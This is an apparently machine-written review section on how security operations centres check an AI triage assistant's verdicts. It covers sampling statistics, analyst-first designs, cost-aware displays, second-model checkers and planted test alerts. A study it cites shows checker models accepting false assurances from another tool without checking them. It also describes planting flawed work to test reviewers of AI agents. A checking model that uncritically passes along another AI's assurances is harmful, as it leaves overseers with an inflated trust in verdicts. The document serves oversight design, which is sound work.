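A SOC can choose who checks the assistant's verdicts, when the checker sees them and what evidence comes with them. Few researchers have tested these choices on security analysts whose assistant is sometimes wrong. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators, describes human oversight as "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence in the review is a study in which ten experts accepted fake threat reports as genuine about as often as they accepted real ones.

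| Arrangement | Errors it mainly reduces | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human review | Both kinds | Time spent on every alert | Security analysts, with phishing emails |
| Automatic closing with sampled review | Wrong benign verdicts that repeat | Most single misses stay closed | Arithmetic only |
| Evidence without a verdict | Both kinds | Analysts must reach their own conclusion | Simulated analysts and 13 non-experts |
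| Analyst decides first | Both kinds | Less time saved, more false alarms | Mostly physicians |
| Output that is quick to verify | Invented or misread evidence | Extra engineering | Analysts in one SOC, without planted errors |
| Confidence tied to costs | Wrong benign verdicts | More false alarms | Simulated analysts |
| Second model as checker | Errors the first model does not share | Computing and more false alarms | Models that review code |
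| Test alerts | None directly; they measure acceptance | Analysts' time | Students without an assistant, airport screeners |

### Review everything, nothing or a sample

In Bono's phishing trial, full review caught 81% of attacks and automatic closing caught 70%. A compromise is to automatically close cases the assistant judges benign and have analysts re-investigate a sample of them.

In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the assistant gave 7,265 benign verdicts, of which 1.5 on average were missed attacks. If a review takes five minutes and exposes 54% of misses, the three policies compare as follows:

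| Policy for benign verdicts | Review time | Missed attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 605 hours | 0.81 |
| Automatic closing | None | 0 |
| Automatic closing with a 5% random sample | 30 hours | 0.04 |

Random sampling is much better at exposing repeated mistakes than at catching individual attacks. An hour of sampling finds no more missed attacks than an hour of full review, and a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular alert. But the same sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 alerts that the assistant closed for the same bad reason, such as an instruction to ignore a whole domain. Once reviewers find one, they can search for the rest.

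People who review the sample should judge each alert before they see the assistant's verdict. In Bono's trial, analysts missed 17% of the test attacks when they worked without the verdict and 46% when a wrong one was on the screen. A sample is small enough that most SOCs can spare the time for the slower method.

The SOC also has to be careful about using closed alerts to suppress later ones. Ndichu and colleagues describe systems that use past decisions to suppress similar alerts, and they note that nobody has yet found an auditable way to do this without creating blind spots that attackers can control. If such a system treats a wrong automatic closure as a confirmed false alarm, similar attacks may stop raising alerts, and would then never appear in a sample of closed alerts.

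### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attack. If a share m of all closed alerts are attacks, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 alerts, the limit is just under 1%. That would be reassuring if a tenth of the alerts were attacks, but it is almost useless when attacks are a fraction of a percent. If the assistant called all 10,000 alerts in the example benign, missing all 50 attacks, a random sample of 300 would still contain no attacks 22% of the time.

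In the example, about 0.02% of the closed alerts are actually attacks. To show that the share is no higher than that, analysts would have to check about 15,000 closed alerts without finding an attack, which is twice as many as the assistant closed. At five minutes each, the checks would take 1,250 hours.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack in the sample. If they catch 83%, as the analysts who worked alone in Bono's trial did, the limit after 300 clean checks is 1.2%, and if they catch 54%, it is 1.8%.

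Collecting results over a longer period helps, but slowly. With the example's error rates, a SOC that gets 100 alerts a day and samples 5% of closed alerts would check about 1,300 a year, which would take about 110 hours. If reviewers found no missed attacks in a year, the upper limit on the share of closed alerts that are missed attacks would be 0.23%. Even perfect reviewers would find a missed attack only once every three or four years.

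### Where to look

Reviewers who check a purely random sample spend most of their time on common, low-risk alerts. Under the checking rule, a check is worth more when the verdict is more likely to be wrong or when a miss would do more damage. Alerts from backup servers and from the systems that control user accounts meet the second condition because an intruder there can do a lot of harm.

Rare alert types deserve extra checks because the SOC knows little about how well the assistant handles them. If a type makes up 1% of closed alerts, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. If none of those three is an attack, the SOC can conclude only that the miss share for that type is below 63%. The assistant could be wrong about half of these alerts without noticeably affecting the overall figures.

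Suppose 500 of 10,000 closed alerts are of a rare type or concern important systems, and include three of the four missed attacks. A random sample of 300 from all the closed alerts would contain 0.12 missed attacks on average. Taking 250 from those 500 and 50 from the rest would raise the average to 1.5 for the same amount of work.

To estimate the total misses from such a sample, the SOC has to scale up each group separately. If reviewers found two missed attacks among the 250, the estimate would be four among the 500. Dividing two by the whole sample of 300 and applying that rate to all 10,000 alerts would give 67, far too many.

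Some checks should still be random, because the SOC may be wrong about which systems matter, and an attacker who learns that nobody checks a certain type of alert can exploit that.

### A simulation in which more review lowers detection

In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) argue that having analysts review every alert can make a SOC catch fewer attacks. They simulated three layers of automated detection that together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. As the share of alerts that analysts review rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

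The drop in detection follows directly from the assumptions. The simulated analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review, and any attack in an alert that nobody reviews counts as caught. If analysts review a share s of the alerts,

detection = 98.4% × (0.90 × s + 1 − s)

With full review, the detection rate is 98.4% × 0.90, or 88.5%. Human review can only lower the rate in this model, because analysts never see events that the automated layers failed to flag. The 90% is an assumption, and no analysts took part. Assuming 95% would give 93.4%.

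The set-up fits a system that automatically blocks everything it flags. In many SOCs, though, an alert has no effect until someone reads it. In those SOCs, unreviewed attacks would count as missed, and detection would rise from about 11% to 88.5% as analysts reviewed more alerts. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of unreviewed alerts causes the decline.

Their equations also don't support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. For a fixed detection threshold, detection and false alarms both change linearly as review increases. If each error and each review has a fixed cost, the cheapest policy is therefore always to review either nothing or everything.

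At the simulation's base rate of 2%, moving from 12% to full review lets through about 17 more attacks per 10,000 events and prevents about 1,170 false alarms. Ignoring analysts' time, full review is better if a missed attack does less harm than about 70 false alarms. That could be true where a false alarm shuts down an oil pipeline, but it is unlikely where a false alarm only blocks one website.

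The simulation doesn't bear on whether analysts should review benign verdicts, since its analysts see only what the system has flagged.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can gather evidence and leave the conclusion to the analyst. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one version of this, called "evaluative AI", in which the system gives the evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none. In triage, the system might show the analyst that a login came from a new country, which suggests an attack, and that the employee had booked travel there, which suggests the login is harmless.

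Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built such a tool for classifying network intrusions. It learns which kinds of information earlier analysts asked for, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, and suggests the most useful kinds for a new alert. It then shows how that information counts for or against each type of attack. The tool uses conventional machine learning, not a language model.

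The study had no records of real analysts to learn from, so it used programs trained to simulate them. With the tool's help, these simulated analysts missed 1.5% fewer attacks on one dataset and 10% fewer on another. In a test with 13 people who were not SOC analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%.

These gains were measured against working without the tool, so they don't show that withholding a verdict is better than giving one. Participants also classified alerts from prepared groups of data, whereas a language-model assistant has to find its own evidence. If it searches the wrong log, the analyst gets a balanced summary of incomplete evidence. This arrangement reduces the influence of a wrong verdict but does little about missing evidence.

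### The analyst decides first

A stricter version requires the analyst to record a judgement before the assistant's verdict appears. Researchers call designs like this "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the mixed results. In experiments with single decisions, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants less inclined to think hard.

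Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order of work mattered, using 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. Both groups then saw a comparison of the two diagnoses. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's answer first did 8.9% better (p = 0.026).

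Deciding first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The trial doesn't show whether deciding first helps people catch wrong advice. It had no planted errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians decided first and still abandoned 35% of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

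Everett and colleagues also found that, in a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A SOC that wants an independent second opinion should have the assistant record its verdict before it sees the analyst's.

Recording the first judgement also lets the SOC act on it even if the analyst later gives in to the assistant. Suppose the SOC investigates every alert the analyst initially calls malicious, whatever the assistant's verdict. If analysts who decide first behave like those who worked alone in Bono's trial, they would catch 83% of the attacks the assistant wrongly labels benign, compared with 54% when they see the verdict first. They would also flag 35% of the harmless emails it labels benign, compared with 14%. In the trial's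 mix of emails, that is about 14 more false alarms for each extra attack caught.

How much time analysts lose by deciding before they see the assistant's verdict depends on the work. Analysts in that trial took 57 minutes per queue without the agent and 50 with it, so deciding first might add little time for emails. For an alert that needs a long chain of lookups, investigating by hand would lose most of the time the assistant saves. A sensible compromise is to have the assistant collect the evidence but show its verdict only after the analyst has answered. No one appears to have tested this on security analysts using planted errors.

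### Output that is quick to verify

A SOC can also leave the verdict in place and make it easier to check. In the university SOC, analysts were much more willing to use the Companion once its reports included screenshots. Banstola and colleagues explain that the model could write only text and that separate software took the screenshots from the original pages. An analyst who saw a screenshot therefore knew that the model had not invented the result.

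Screenshots protect well against invented evidence but poorly against an incomplete search. Analysts seldom questioned the Companion's thoroughness. They asked for more evidence on 6 of the 108 tickets, pointed out a missed step on 4 and asked for a wider search on 2. The searches may usually have been good enough, but the study included no planted errors to test whether analysts would notice a bad one.

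An assistant's report should therefore also list every search, with the machine and period it covered and the number of records it returned. Listing sources may also help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. But people can read a source and still accept a wrong answer, as physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did. A link is therefore useful only if the reader correctly judges whether the source supports the conclusion.

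### Confidence tied to costs

An assistant that shows "92% benign" leaves the analyst to work out whether an 8% chance of an attack is acceptable. A cost-aware display compares the probability of an attack with the escalation threshold and recommends whether to escalate the alert.

In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, the analyst escalated alerts that scored at least 50% with the plain display, at least 70% with raw confidence scores and at least 9.1% with the cost-aware display.

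| Classifier and display | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, plain | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression, cost-aware | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, plain | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest, cost-aware | 77 | 18,007 |

The table shows the effect of lowering a cut-off when the simulated analyst always follows the recommendations. Real analysts might ignore them, especially after being sent to investigate many harmless alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study of 25 students and 15 practitioners to test this. Parts of their description read as though recruitment had already happened, but they call the study future work and report no results.

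The probabilities would also need adjusting for a real queue, where attacks are rarer than in the test data, which contain tens of thousands of them. If half the cases in a dataset are attacks, a score of 9.1% means odds of one to ten. In a queue where only 0.5% of alerts are attacks, the same evidence would put the chance of an attack at about 0.05%. A SOC that kept using the original scores would investigate far too many alerts.

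The closest evidence from people is the trial in which physicians made better diagnoses when they saw accuracy ratings with a traffic light, but those ratings did not account for costs.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check verdicts without using analysts' time, but it may accept the first model's errors. *Trusting the Tool*, from October 2026, tested how eleven model configurations from four vendors treat claims from another tool when they look for security flaws in code. The researchers gave the models notes from a code-analysis program and made some of the notes false. These included false assurances, which described a safety check that was missing from the code, and false alarms, which described an existing check as missing.

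DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed code samples when the notes were true but only 64% when they gave false assurances. Of seven models the researchers tested later, four lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. The DeepSeek model even did better with them, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

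The same model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When explicitly asked to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This suggests that it could usually find the error in an assurance but often didn't look for it unless asked. Two of the eleven configurations instead disputed assurances somewhat more often than alarms.

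A benign verdict is a kind of assurance, so a second model that reads the first model's report may be worst at catching the most dangerous error, which is a real attack marked benign. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used code, not alerts. Also, any model that read the code carefully could see the missing check, whereas an attack may not appear in any log the second model can see.

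Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on one set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, where the gain could be due to chance. Using a separate request to check each claim, then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, worked better. On new code, the DeepSeek model's accuracy with false assurances rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). A second model gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

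Even a sceptical checker helps only with errors it does not share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about human readers who check an AI system's eye diagnoses. In the first example of 1,000 alerts, the assistant missed 2 of 20 attacks and correctly called 931 harmless alerts benign. Suppose a second model with the same error rates checks the 933 benign verdicts. If its errors are independent of the assistant's, it catches an average of 1.8 of the two missed attacks and adds about 47 false alarms. If half of the assistant's misses come from a cause that affects both models, the second model catches an average of only 0.9 and may still add about 47 false alarms.

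To make shared errors less likely, a SOC can choose a checking model from another vendor, give it access to different logs and withhold the first model's verdict from it. The SOC should also test the checker on attacks that the first model missed, because a checker with 95% recall overall could still miss most of those.

### Test alerts in the queue

A SOC can find out how often its analysts accept wrong benign verdicts by planting some. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for putting known attacks into a SOC's network traffic, either live or in a separate copy. The software combines recorded pieces of real attacks, such as a scan followed by a break-in, and changes the addresses to match the organisation's own. It then compares the analysts' reports with the attacks it inserted.

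A trial of the method involved 124 students, who worked mostly in pairs. Half of the groups had the standard detection rules, and the other half had the same rules minus 2,753 that mainly produced distracting alerts. About 57% of groups with the standard rules reported at least one of the two planted attacks, compared with 71% of groups with fewer rules. The groups with fewer rules also had about three times the odds of reporting the quieter attack, which raised only one high-priority alert. The method can therefore detect the effect of a fairly small change in a SOC's set-up.

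The students had no assistant, knew that at least one attack was coming, and had much less experience than working analysts. Rosso and colleagues also counted an attack as found if a report gave the right addresses, whether or not the students understood what had happened.

If the SOC plants an attack and lets the assistant judge it, the assistant may get it right, which leaves the analysts' reliance on it untested. To test that reliance, the SOC has to attach a wrong benign verdict and a plausible explanation to the attack, as Bono did. Both tests are useful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns people who review the work of AI agents inside AI companies, proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. It reports that nobody has yet published such a test of reviewers who work behind AI monitors.

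Airports have long used this kind of test. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag. Under European rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample judged that 34% of the images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation. That share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray.

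If analysts can recognise a test, the results will look too good. A SOC should build test alerts from attacks on systems like its own and avoid giveaways, such as an address that belongs to its testing team. It should also tell analysts that tests take place. It should record each test somewhere analysts can't see, so that a supervisor can stop the response before anyone disconnects a real server.

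Test alerts may improve analysts' performance as well as measure it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people missed more targets when targets appeared in 2% of images than when they appeared in 50%, partly because they looked at fewer objects in each image. Test alerts show analysts simulated attacks more often than real ones occur and give them feedback that real work seldom provides. If the SOC stops testing, its analysts may therefore perform worse than their last scores suggest.

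### How many test alerts a SOC needs

About 30 test decisions are enough to tell whether a team's miss rate is closer to the 17% of Bono's unaided analysts or the 46% of those who saw a wrong benign verdict. The SOC could treat ten or more misses as a sign of the higher rate. A team with a true miss rate of 17% would reach ten misses about 2% of the time, and a team with a true rate of 46% would have fewer than ten about 6% of the time.

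Comparing two arrangements, such as showing analysts the verdict at once and having them decide first, takes more decisions because both rates are uncertain. A SOC needs about 40 decisions with each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 17% and 46% at the usual 5% significance level.

These numbers assume independent decisions, but one careless analyst may miss several tests, and one convincing email may fool everyone. If each analyst makes k decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same analyst is ρ, the SOC should multiply the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With four decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, the sample of 40 becomes 64. The tests should also use many different attacks.

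Small improvements are much harder to detect. Showing that a new report layout reduces the miss rate from 46% to 36% would take about 380 decisions with each layout. A small SOC can therefore discover that its analysts accept far too many wrong verdicts, but it will usually need to pool results with other SOCs to learn which small changes help.
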